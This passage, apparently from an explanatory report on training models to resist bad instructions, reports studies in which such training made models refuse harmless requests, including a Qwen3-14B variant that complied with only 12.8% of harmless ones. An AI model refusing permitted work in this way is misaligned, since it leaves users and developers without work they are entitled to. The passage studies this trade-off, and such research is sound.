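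Nobody in these studies trained a model to distrust correct markers, but related experiments show that caution spreads easily to harmless requests. When Guo and colleagues left out the tasks that penalize needless refusals, average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

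Zheng and colleagues saw a more extreme case when they trained Qwen3-14B without reasoning. The model complied with only 0.15% of harmful requests, but also with only 12.8% of harmless ones. When trained with reasoning, it complied with 31.8% of harmful requests and 96.4% of harmless ones. A developer that measured only resistance to bad instructions would have preferred the version trained without reasoning, even though it refused most harmless requests.

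A model that distrusts only instructions that could do serious harm will refuse fewer genuine ones. If 1% of genuine developer instructions are of this kind, refusing all of them would affect 100 of the 10,000 in the example, and the model would still follow the hints-only rule. The developers who wrote those 100 would need another way to get their work done, such as a login and a permission check in software outside the model.
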